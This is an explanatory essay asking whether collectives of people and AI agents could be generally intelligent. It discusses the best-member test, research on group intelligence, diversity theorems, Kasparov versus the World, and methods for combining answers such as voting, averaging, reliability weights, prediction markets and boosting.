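# Can general intelligence emerge from the combined contributions of millions of people and AI agents?

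## What would it mean for a collective to be generally intelligent?

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to do better than its best member would alone. Wikipedia, open-source software projects and scientific fields are the usual examples. General intelligence is the ability to do the whole range of cognitive tasks that people routinely do. AI companies mostly pursue it by training one large model. In a generally intelligent collective, many people and AI systems would instead each supply an answer, a piece of work, some data or a trained model, and some process would combine these into a system whose abilities cover that range.

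Most of the AI systems that could take part are built on language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. What a model learns is stored in billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. An agent is an AI system, usually a language model with other software around it, that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and exchanging messages. A contributor is any person or AI system whose answer, work, data or model goes into the collective result. A verifier is a test, scorer or proof checker that checks whether a piece of work is correct, or better than another. Software engineers can use automated tests as verifiers, but a doctor deciding whether to operate usually has no verifier, at least until afterwards.

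### How general is "general"?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition, arguing that human cognition is not itself general and that the word "cognitive" excludes physical tasks such as walking. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) criticizes the phrase "human-level". People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or budget of time and resources, so the claim that a machine performs "at the level of a human" has no fixed reference point.

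Both objections to the wording are fair, so a claim of generality should come with a list of tasks. Neither objection shows that the ability doesn't exist.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a zero for long-term memory storage. These scores are a year old, and newer models have come out since. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks,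 uses a coarser scale that runs from mastering several task domains, to mastering most of them, to mastering all human cognitive tasks. It treats metacognition, such as knowing when to ask a person for clarification, as a prerequisite for generality, and physical skill as optional.

Hendrycks and colleagues set the bar for general intelligence at "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", meaning the skills of one educated adult rather than everyone's skills combined. A group that includes one well-educated adult therefore clears the bar if the others hand her every task, but that wouldn't be an achievement of the group. Finding out what the rest of the group adds requires comparing the group's performance with that of its individual members.

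### The best-member test

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write the comparison as an inequality:

$$g(f_1, \dots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_i f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is what contributor $i$ produces alone for problem $x$, $\mathcal{I}$ is the structure through which the $n$ contributors interact, and $g$ is what the group produces. The comparison requires that someone can score both sides on the same scale. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly easier criterion from organisational psychology. A team reaches "strong synergy" if it matches or exceeds its best member, while "weak synergy" requires only that it exceed the average of its members.

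An example with three doctors shows the gap between the two standards. Each doctor judges, yes or no, whether each of ten patients has a certain disease. Doctor A gets nine right and Doctors B and C get six each, so the average is seven. The group's answer for each patient is the majority vote.

| | Patients misjudged, if B and C share some errors | Patients misjudged, if B and C share none |
|---|---|---|
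| Doctor A | 10 | 10 |
| Doctor B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Doctor C | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Majority vote | 3, 4 (eight right) | none (ten right) |

With shared errors, the vote scores eight. That beats the average, so a report on this group could truthfully claim a gain from working together, but the patients would have done better with Doctor A alone. With separate errors, the vote scores ten and beats every doctor. Each doctor's own score is the same in both columns, so the difference comes from how much their mistakes coincide. Correlated errors, the mistakes that contributors tend to make together, therefore strongly affect what a crowd can do.

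Pappu and colleagues measure the shortfall as the best member's score minus the team's, divided by the best member's score. The doctors with shared errors have a shortfall of one ninth, or 11%. Pappu and colleagues found shortfalls between 6.3% and 41.1% for teams of four language models that discussed benchmark questions freely, so real teams do fail the stricter test.

If any member answers a single yes-or-no question correctly, the group can only tie with its best member on that question. A group can beat its best member over a series of questions, by using A's answer for one patient and B's for another, or on a problem where it produces something that no member had. In both columns of the table, at least one doctor judged each patient correctly, so a group that always chose the right doctor's answer would score ten out of ten in either case. Pappu and colleagues use the share of questions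 that at least one member answers correctly as the ceiling for what a team could gain by recognising and using its members' expertise.

What the score measures also matters. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a large accounting firm, which can complete work faster than one accountant. Such a firm passes the test on volume even if its best accountant could have done any one of the audits alone.

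Authors disagree about whether a collective's members must communicate with each other. In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) distinguish the "wisdom of crowds", in which somebody combines independent judgments, often by averaging, from collective intelligence proper, which comes from interaction and mutual feedback. Li and colleagues go further and require that the group have no predefined hierarchy or protocol. That condition makes sense for the social network they study, where two million AI agents post as they like, but applied everywhere it would exclude hospitals and companies. They also say that agents that never read one another's output are equivalent to separate individuals. This is true on a social network, where nothing combines the posts, but the three doctors never confer and their vote can still beat Doctor A. The best-member test works the same way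 whether members work independently, talk to each other or follow a strict hierarchy.

### One task, many tasks, the full range

Suppose the doctors pass. The result supports a narrow claim, that this group, combined in this way, does better on one task. It would take more to show that the same group beats its best member on many kinds of task, say diagnosis, budgeting and the translation of a leaflet. A majority vote suits yes-or-no questions and is little help in writing a treatment plan. The rival changes as well, because the best diagnostician is seldom the best translator. (Psychologists have looked for a general ability of this kind in human groups, under the name "c-factor".)

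Calling a collective generally intelligent makes an even stronger claim, that the group can do tasks across the full human range, including tasks that no member can do. What this means depends on who the members are.

A collective could consist entirely of narrow AI agents, with one handling text and mathematics, another images, another sound, and a program sending each task to the agent that suits it. The collective would have a wider range than any of its agents, although on each task it would only match its specialist. If the range were wide enough, this would be what some writers call patchwork AGI, and it resembles Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a large stock of separate services. But routing can only use abilities that some member already has. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, and a thousand copies of it taking a vote would still score zero. A shared notebook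 might change what the group can do, but whether it counts as memory is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably say it doesn't, since they designed their tests to reveal weaknesses hidden by what they call "compensatory strategies".

The human members of a mixed collective can already do the range of routine tasks, so the claim that the collective is generally intelligent has to be about work beyond any one person, such as designing an airliner. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A collective that outperformed each of its members in every area but fell short of an entire research field would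 be somewhere between the two.

### Aggregation, assembly and weight merging

To see how contributions might combine, suppose that a thousand doctors, pharmacists, patients and AI agents want to find out whether a cheap drug, already approved for another illness, could slow a rare lung disease. AI agents already search for new uses of old drugs, and Genewein and colleagues mention systems in which many agents propose hypotheses and pit them against each other in tournaments.

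Aggregation combines several complete answers to the same question into one. Each contributor considers the whole matter and states a probability that the drug works, and a coordinator takes the average:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$

The coordinator could also take a vote, or give more weight to people with a good record. Combining answers this way takes little effort and needs no conversation, but it discards the reasons behind the answers. Suppose 999 contributors say 60% and one pharmacist says 2%, because she alone knows that the drug is toxic to patients with this disease. Her answer lowers the average by only about 0.06 percentage points.

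Assembly combines different pieces of work into one product. Some agents collect the published trials. A chemist works out whether the drug reaches lung tissue, a statistician compares the records of patients who happened to take it for other reasons, the patients report side effects, and a doctor turns all this into a plan for a clinical trial. None of them answers the question alone. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The pharmacist's warning now has its own place in the product and can stop the whole project. But the pieces have to fit together. If the chemist studied one dose and the statistician another, the conclusion may be wrong even if every piece is sound. Genewein and colleagues describe a "cognitive division of labor" that could let a group of agents get around the limits of any one model,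 such as how much text it can take in at a time.

Weight merging combines contributions inside the numerical parameters of one model. Fifty hospitals start with identical copies of a model whose weights are $\theta$. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patient records and obtains a change in the weights, $\Delta_i$, and a central server applies the average change:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \Delta_i$$

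Merging weights produces a single model, rather than a number or a report. Anyone can question it about this drug or the next one without further help from the contributors. People can't combine their knowledge this way because nobody can average two brains. Genewein and colleagues list sharing averaged training updates among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence, provided the AI instances are of the same kind. Weight merging also makes it harder to distinguish a collective from a single model. A language model that has learned from the writing of millions of people is, in a sense, already a merger of their contributions.

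A real project might well use all three. Agents could assemble the evidence, a panel could vote on it, and developers could then train the next model on the files.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, each mindless by itself. He called these processes "agents", but they are on the scale of a simple subroutine, whereas today's agents are whole AI systems. Minsky thought such parts produce intelligence only when they join in particular ways, and he did not expect a single principle to explain how. If he was right, every person is a general intelligence made from parts that lack it. The precedent is limited, though, because evolution had a very long time to arrange those parts.

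Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* traces the history of the "global brain", the network of all people together with their computers, knowledge bases and communication links. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer described society as an organism but thought the likeness failed for mental life, because consciousness is concentrated in one part of an animal's body but spread throughout a society. In the 1930s the Belgian documentalist Paul Otlet and the novelist H. G. Wells imagined a permanent store of everything known, accessible to everyone. Heylighen thinks Wikipedia comes close to this, but a store of knowledge is still far from a brain that makes decisions and solves problems.

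A more mystical tradition runs from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin to the physicist Peter Russell, who coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982. Its most scientific-looking argument is that the Earth has almost as many people as a brain has neurons, about 10 billion, and that complex systems tend to jump to a new level of organisation once they have enough parts with fast enough connections. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy and notes that the tradition never explained how or why the new level would emerge.

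In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice at any speed, much as humans do work that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and one can improve it by adding members or organising them better. Under Bostrom's definition, quoted in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, the collective's performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", so existing corporations don't qualify. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* still counts them as strong examples of collective intelligence.

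A collective has handicaps that a single faster mind does not. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that somebody has to split the task into parts that can be done in parallel, and that communication between the parts takes time. Ten people searching the internet separately for a fact find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas one person who thinks ten times faster finds it ten times sooner. The guide concludes that a comparable fast mind could do nearly anything a collective can, except perhaps when the group's members bring different knowledge and approaches.

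Bostrom himself thought that some problems can't be solved piecemeal, because they have many interlocking parts and no intermediate steps that anyone can verify independently. He suggested that these might include certain scientific breakthroughs, some strategy and art, and perhaps much of philosophy. A loosely integrated collective could not solve such problems directly, however many members it had. It might still solve them indirectly, by first using work that can be divided to make itself more intelligent.

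## Do groups of people have a general ability to solve problems?

In 1904 Charles Spearman showed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. Psychologists summarise this tendency in a single score, *g*, or general intelligence. If groups behave the same way, a group that is good at solving puzzles should also tend to be good at planning and negotiating, and it would make sense to speak of the group's own intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) tested this by giving groups something like an IQ test.

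### The c factor

In the first of their two studies, 40 groups of three randomly assigned people worked together for up to five hours. Each person took an intelligence test alone. The groups then solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made joint moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Factor analysis turns a table of such correlations into a small number of underlying scores, called factors, and reports how much of the variation between groups each factor accounts for. If there are $k$ tasks and every pair has the same correlation $r$, the first factor's share is:

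$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.28, this gives a first factor that accounts for 42% of the variation in scores. Woolley and colleagues found that the first factor, which they named *c* for collective intelligence, accounted for 43%, and the next for only 18%. In tests of individuals, *g* usually accounts for 30–50%, so *c* is in that range. But the percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because five completely unrelated tasks would still give a first factor of at least 20%. A correlation of 0.28 also means that a group's score on one task accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores on another.

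A group's *c* score predicted its result at checkers fairly well (a correlation of 0.52), but its members' intelligence did not. In the second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor explained 44% of the variation in scores, and the final task was to design a building under strict rules. More intelligent people did better when 63 people did the design task alone (0.33), but the average intelligence of a group's members did not significantly predict the group's result (0.18). Across both studies, *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19).

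Three other measures predicted *c* better. Groups scored higher if their members did well on average at a test of social sensitivity, which involves guessing what people are feeling from photographs of their eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (−0.41), although only some groups wore the badges that recorded who spoke. Groups with more women scored higher (0.23), largely because women did better on the eye test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

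These results compare groups with other groups, so a high *c* score doesn't mean that a group passes the best-member test. A common factor could have appeared even if every group in the study had done 20% worse than its best member could do alone.

### Is c real, and is it just IQ?

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and concluded that the general factor explains little about performance on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some of the correlation between tasks was spurious, because a group that makes little effort will score badly on all of them, even if the tasks are unrelated. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data don't support this explanation, but agreed that the field needs better measures.

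*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) collects figures that can be used to check the complaint that *c* is weak. In Woolley's first study, *c* accounts for about half of the variation between groups on the visual puzzles but only a tenth on brainstorming. It accounts for an average of 31% across all five tasks, and 22% across the tasks in the second study. Some statisticians trust a factor only if it accounts for at least 50%. However, Rowe and colleagues point out that the figure was 30% for an ordinary IQ test taken by 85 individuals. Anyone who rejects *c* for this reason would also have to reject many of the tests behind *g*.

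Failed replications are a more serious problem. Barlow and Dennis had 86 groups work together through a text-based online tool, and groups that did well on one task were no more likely to do well on another. Their paper, *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, concludes that *c* is really an ability to work well face to face. That doesn't fit all the evidence, since Woolley and her co-authors had found a factor of the usual size in 36 groups that communicated by text chat. The choice of tasks may matter more. Barlow and Dennis used open-ended tasks, such as thinking of ways to bring tourists to a town, and Rowe and colleagues doubt that these tasks measure anything reliably.

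Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, did find a general factor across three studies with 106 groups, but concluded that the members' individual IQ accounted for all of it. They found no benefit from having more women or from taking turns. The two best-known failures to replicate *c* therefore contradict each other, since members' intelligence made no difference to the groups in Barlow and Dennis's experiment. Part of the reason is probably that Bates and Gupta's battery included tasks very close to those in individual IQ tests, such as filling in missing letters. A group IQ test made from such items will measure the members' individual IQ.

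Rowe and colleagues reviewed 19 samples and found that every attempt by Woolley or her co-authors to reproduce *c* succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers failed at least partly. When they pooled the results, *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on later tasks, compared with 0.06 for members' average IQ. But earlier reviews of a much larger literature put the correlation between members' IQ and group performance at 0.28, about the same as the figure for *c*. About 80% of the studies of *c* were too small to detect the effects they tested for.

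The largest analysis so far, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and reported strong support for a general factor. The way a group collaborated was the best predictor of its score, about twice as important as its members' skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). The analysis answers the objection about small samples but not the one about independence, since Woolley and Thomas Malone co-wrote both this paper and the 2010 one.

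In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed a dataset of the same size and found that a model with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, fitted better than the alternatives. The model is hierarchical, so it keeps the general factor, but it makes *c* look less like a single ability.

Some groups do better than others across a range of short tasks, probably partly because of how they work together. Researchers haven't settled how much of the difference comes from having cleverer members, or whether the pattern holds for open-ended work or for groups much larger than five people.

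### Can diverse groups beat the best individuals?

If the way people work together matters, their differences may matter too. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed that a team picked at random from a diverse pool of intelligent problem solvers can beat a team of the pool's best performers. They supported this with a theorem and a computer simulation.

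The theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value $V(x)$. One solution, $x^*$, is the best. A problem solver is a rule $\varphi$ that starts from a solution $x$ and stops at another, $\varphi(x)$, which is never worse. Running the same rule again from its stopping point changes nothing. A group works as a relay, so that when one solver gets stuck, another continues from the same place. Hong and Page made three further assumptions:

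- Every solver has at least one starting point from which it fails to reach $x^*$.
- At every solution other than $x^*$, at least one solver in the pool can move on.
- One solver has a higher average result than all the others.

Suppose there are four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and two solvers, Ann and Ben.

| Starting solution | Ann stops at | Ben stops at | Ann and Ben in relay stop at |
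|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3 | 4 |

Ann is the better solver, but two copies of Ann still get stuck at 3, while Ann and Ben together always reach 4. The theorem extends this to random selection from a pool with unlimited copies of each solver. If we draw enough solvers and keep only the best performers, they will all be copies of Ann. A large enough random group will almost certainly include both Ann and Ben, so it will do better than the group of best performers.

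In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because Hong and Page forgot to require that no two solutions have the same value, so a solver can move from one solution to another without improving anything. It is trivial because the assumptions already imply that the whole pool of solvers always succeeds and that no solver always succeeds alone. The theorem then compares a group containing every solver with a group containing many copies of one solver.

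Thompson also objects to how Page applied the theorem. Page advised employers choosing 200 people from thousands of smart applicants to look for difference instead of just taking the top scorers. But the theorem covers only groups so large that they almost certainly contain every type of solver in the pool. It doesn't apply to smaller groups, and employers can't clone applicants. Copies of a person wouldn't behave like copies of Ann anyway. Thompson writes that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, while ten people would probably divide up the walls.

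Hong and Page's simulation doesn't depend on their theorem, so it has to be judged separately. They gave random values to 2,000 points arranged in a circle. Each solver had three different step lengths between 1 and 20 and tried them in turn, moving whenever a step led to a higher value. There were 6,840 possible solvers, and ten random ones working together did better than a group of the ten best individual solvers. Thompson reproduced this result. She then built groups with the greatest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's measure, and all of them did worse than the median random group. She concludes that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew.

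Thompson is right about the theorem, but her own data give some support to the intuition behind it. Three of the ten best solvers in her run had the same step lengths, 6, 10 and 17, in different orders. A solver gets stuck when none of its steps leads upwards, in any order. These three therefore get stuck at exactly the same points and can't help each other move on, which is another case of correlated errors.

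*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication and analysis of Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models can't reliably show when. The models also leave out much of what makes group work hard. Every solver in the relay can always tell whether a new solution is better than the old one, so nobody has to persuade anyone else.

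### Companies and science

Real organisations seem to offer much stronger evidence than groups of three in a laboratory. Companies design and build airliners, and physicists have together worked out modern physics, though no single person could do either alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts this but argues that it proves less than it seems to, because a company thinks no better than its best employee on a task that nobody can divide. Different teams can work on an airliner's wings, engines and software, but a company that hires a thousand more engineers can't combine their minds into one much cleverer engineer. Bostrom's distinction between collective and quality superintelligence rests on much the same idea.

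The central ideas in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed an exceptional individual, but the finished proof also needed other people. Andrew Wiles worked on it largely alone for about seven years, and adding a hundred ordinary mathematicians would probably not have made him faster. But other people did more than save him time. He relied on an earlier result by Ken Ribet, which showed that Fermat's theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. After Wiles announced his proof in 1993, refereeing uncovered a serious gap he had missed, which he repaired the following year with the help of his former student Richard Taylor.

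So the limit that Yudkowsky describes applies to single steps of thought more than to whole problems. How much it restricts groups depends largely on how small the indivisible steps are, which is hard to know in advance. Chess is a useful test because choosing a move looks like a single step.

### Kasparov versus the World

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, began a game against anyone who wanted to join. Microsoft hosted it on its MSN Gaming Zone website. Kasparov played White, and each side had 24 hours per move. Four young players, Étienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz, were official advisers and published recommendations. The public then voted, and Black played the move with the most votes. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part.

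Most of them contributed only votes. The analysis came from a much smaller group led by Krush, who was fifteen. She and her helpers collected and organised the lines proposed on a public bulletin board. Some came from grandmasters and others from amateurs with chess programs. Her suggestion for Black's tenth move led to a position not known from earlier games, and the voters followed her recommendations for most of the game.

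Kasparov won in October, after 62 moves. He said that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

The result supports Yudkowsky in one respect, since 50,000 people together didn't match Kasparov. But the best-member test compares a team with its own strongest members, and Kasparov wasn't on the World team, so his victory doesn't show that the team failed it. The World probably played better than Krush would have alone, since few players of her strength could have held the world champion for so long. It's impossible to be sure, because neither Krush nor any of the grandmasters who helped her played Kasparov alone with a computer and 24 hours for each move. Kasparov could also read the World team's bulletin board, an advantage he wouldn't have had against one person thinking in private.

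If the team gained from working together, it was because the work of choosing a move could be partly divided. One person could examine Black's most obvious reply while another examined a sacrifice, and a computer could check both for blunders. Someone still had to judge which resulting position was best, and having more voters helped little with that. On move 58, Krush's recommendation did not reach the website in time, and the voters chose a different move. Her move might not have saved the game, but most voters never saw the analysis behind it.

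## How can many separate answers be combined into one better answer?

Most of the voters in the game against Kasparov seem to have added little to the analysis of a few strong players. But the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that, under certain conditions, a large enough crowd of mediocre voters is almost never wrong. The chess voters didn't meet those conditions, because most followed the same recommendation.

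### Voting

Condorcet considered a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each of $n$ voters has the same probability $p$ of choosing the right one. The voters' mistakes are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong tells us nothing about the others. If $n$ is odd, the probability that the majority is right is:

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The sum covers every outcome in which more than half of the voters are right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, three voters produce a correct majority 65% of the time, 11 voters 75% and 101 voters about 98%. For any $p$ above one half, the chance of a correct majority approaches 100% as the crowd grows. If $p$ is below one half, that chance falls toward zero, and 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 2% of the time.

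Real gains are usually smaller. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports on three AI classifiers that sorted the speakers at city council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single classifier. Independent classifiers with the same accuracies would have reached about 94%, but these three ran on the same underlying model and differed only in their input, so they shared many mistakes.

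A vote also settles only one question at a time, and the majority's answers to linked questions can contradict each other even if each voter's own answers are consistent.

### Averaging

If the answer is a number, the simplest way to combine estimates is to average them. Let $x_i$ be contributor $i$'s estimate, $\bar{x}$ the average and $\theta$ the true value. Then:

$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

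The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, which is how widely their estimates spread around the crowd's average. Scott Page, the economist who worked with Lu Hong on diverse problem solvers, calls this the diversity prediction theorem.

Suppose three people estimate how many patients in a city have a rare disease, and the true number is 100. They say 80, 110 and 140. Their average is 110, so the crowd's squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. The diversity of the estimates, which is their average squared distance from 110, is 600. Subtracting 600 from 700 gives the crowd's squared error of 100.

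Diversity can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds even if the members aren't independent or competent. But the crowd isn't guaranteed to do better than its best member. In the example, the person who said 110 did exactly as well as the crowd.

Increasing a crowd's diversity can also make its average less accurate, so the identity is not a reason to recruit the most varied crowd possible. If a fourth person joins and says 20, diversity rises from 600 to about 1,970, but the average squared error rises by more, from 700 to 2,125. The new average is 87.5, which is further from the truth than before.

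### Weighting by reliability

A simple vote treats a specialist and a beginner alike. If contributors' errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives each contributor a weight that depends on their accuracy $p$:

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each contributor's weight is the logarithm of the odds that they are right. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and adding the logarithms of numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. Someone who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20, while someone who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1 and a weight of 0.41. The first person outweighs five of the second, whose combined weight is 2.03, but not six, whose combined weight is 2.43. A contributor who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is right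 less often has a negative weight, because the opposite of their answer is the better guess.

When all voters are equally accurate, the rule reduces to a simple majority, but it also tells us how much to trust each result. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the formula. If the majority is ahead by $d$ votes, it is right with probability:

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}$$

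When equally accurate, independent voters choose between two answers, the probability that the majority is right depends on its lead in votes, not on the size of the crowd. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, with ties broken at random, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. A 2–0 or 501–499 vote among such advisers would also be right 84.5% of the time, so a narrow result is weak evidence even in a huge crowd.

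To use these weights, somebody has to know how accurate each contributor is, which normally means comparing past answers with the truth. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for cases where nobody knows the truth. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Take the majority vote on each question as a provisional answer.
2. Score every contributor against the provisional answers.
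3. Vote again, using weights based on those scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

The full method works with probabilities instead of definite answers. It also estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can identify a doctor who often misses a disease but rarely diagnoses it in healthy people.

Dawid and Skene assumed that contributors make their mistakes independently. If they don't, the method can give the best contributor the least weight, as in the example of the three doctors. When B and C made their mistakes on different patients, the majority was right about all ten, so the method would score the doctors correctly, with nine for A and six each for B and C. When B and C both misjudged patients 3 and 4, the majority was wrong about those two, so the method would mark A down for disagreeing, scoring A at seven and B and C at eight each. The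 second vote would then give B and C more weight than A and repeat the same two errors.

### Prediction markets

Reliability weights are based on a contributor's past record, so they can miss someone with an ordinary record who knows something decisive about one question. The pharmacist was the only person who knew the lung drug was toxic, but she barely moved the average of a thousand opinions. In a prediction market, she could bet on what she knew.

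Suppose traders can buy and sell a contract that pays \$1 if the drug succeeds in a trial and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 60 cents, the market's estimate of the chance of success is roughly 60%. The pharmacist thinks the contract is worth 2 cents, so she sells, and her sales push the price down. How far it falls depends on how much money she has and on whether the other traders take her selling as a sign that she knows something they don't.

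Under one standard assumption, that traders bet so as to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth and ignore what others' trades reveal, the price has a simple formula:

$$\text{price} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\, p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is trader $i$'s probability and $s_i$ is their share of all the money. If a thousand traders start with equal amounts, the price is the ordinary average of their probabilities, so the pharmacist still makes almost no difference. The market improves on the average later, as money moves to the traders who were right. If the drug fails, her money grows about 2.4-fold, while everyone else loses about 0.1% of theirs. After eight similar questions where only she was right, she would own more than half of the money, and the price would mostly reflect her opinion.

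So a market gives more influence to traders who have been right, without a coordinator who keeps records. But traders who are rich for other reasons get more influence than they deserve, and the market only works for questions that somebody eventually settles. If the drug's sponsors cancel the trial because the price is low, nobody finds out whether the pharmacist was right.

### Boosting

All of these methods leave the contributors unchanged. When the contributors are machine-learning models, the people who train them can also choose what each one learns. *Confidence-Credibility Aware Weighted Ensembles of Small LLMs Outperform Large LLMs* (2025) lists three common ways to do this. Bagging trains each model on a different random sample of the data. Stacking trains an extra model to combine the others' outputs. Boosting trains the models one after another, with each one trained mainly on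 the examples that earlier models got wrong.

Boosting is a way to turn a method that does only slightly better than guessing (a "weak learner") into one that is almost perfect. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that this is always possible, which settled a theoretical question from the late 1980s. He and Yoav Freund later developed the practical version, AdaBoost.

Suppose a first model classifies ten training examples and gets seven right. AdaBoost raises the weight of the three missed examples and lowers the weight of the other seven until each group carries half of the total weight. The first model does no better than chance on the reweighted examples, so a second model can only succeed by learning something different. At the end, all the models vote, and a model with a weighted error rate of $\varepsilon$ gets a voting weight of $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. This is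 the log-odds rule again, since halving every weight doesn't change the result.

If every model is right on at least a fraction $\frac{1}{2}+\gamma$ of its weighted examples, then after $T$ rounds the combined answer's error on the training examples is at most $e^{-2\gamma^2 T}$. If every model is right 60% of the time, $\gamma$ is 0.1, and 231 rounds are enough to bring this error below 1%.

Condorcet had to assume that voters' mistakes don't coincide, whereas boosting trains models so that their mistakes differ. However, it needs training examples with known answers, and if some of those answers are wrong, much of the later models' training goes into learning the errors. The bound also doesn't cover new examples. It would be hard to build a crowd of people this way, because nobody can retrain each person on exactly what the previous one got wrong.

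### Why numbers alone fail

For contributors whose errors are correlated, there is a simple estimate of how much a larger crowd helps. Suppose that every contributor's error has the same variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared size of the error), and that every pair of errors has the same correlation $r$. The variance of the crowd's average error is then:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

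With $m$ independent contributors it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of contributors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1960s because a hundred interviews in one village give them less information than a hundred interviews across a country. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches a limit of $1/r$.

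| Actual contributors | Worth if $r = 0$ | Worth if $r = 0.1$ | Worth if $r = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 2.5 |

When contributors' errors have a correlation of even 0.1, the average of a million answers is only about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones. Averaging cancels out the errors particular to each contributor, but not the error they all share.

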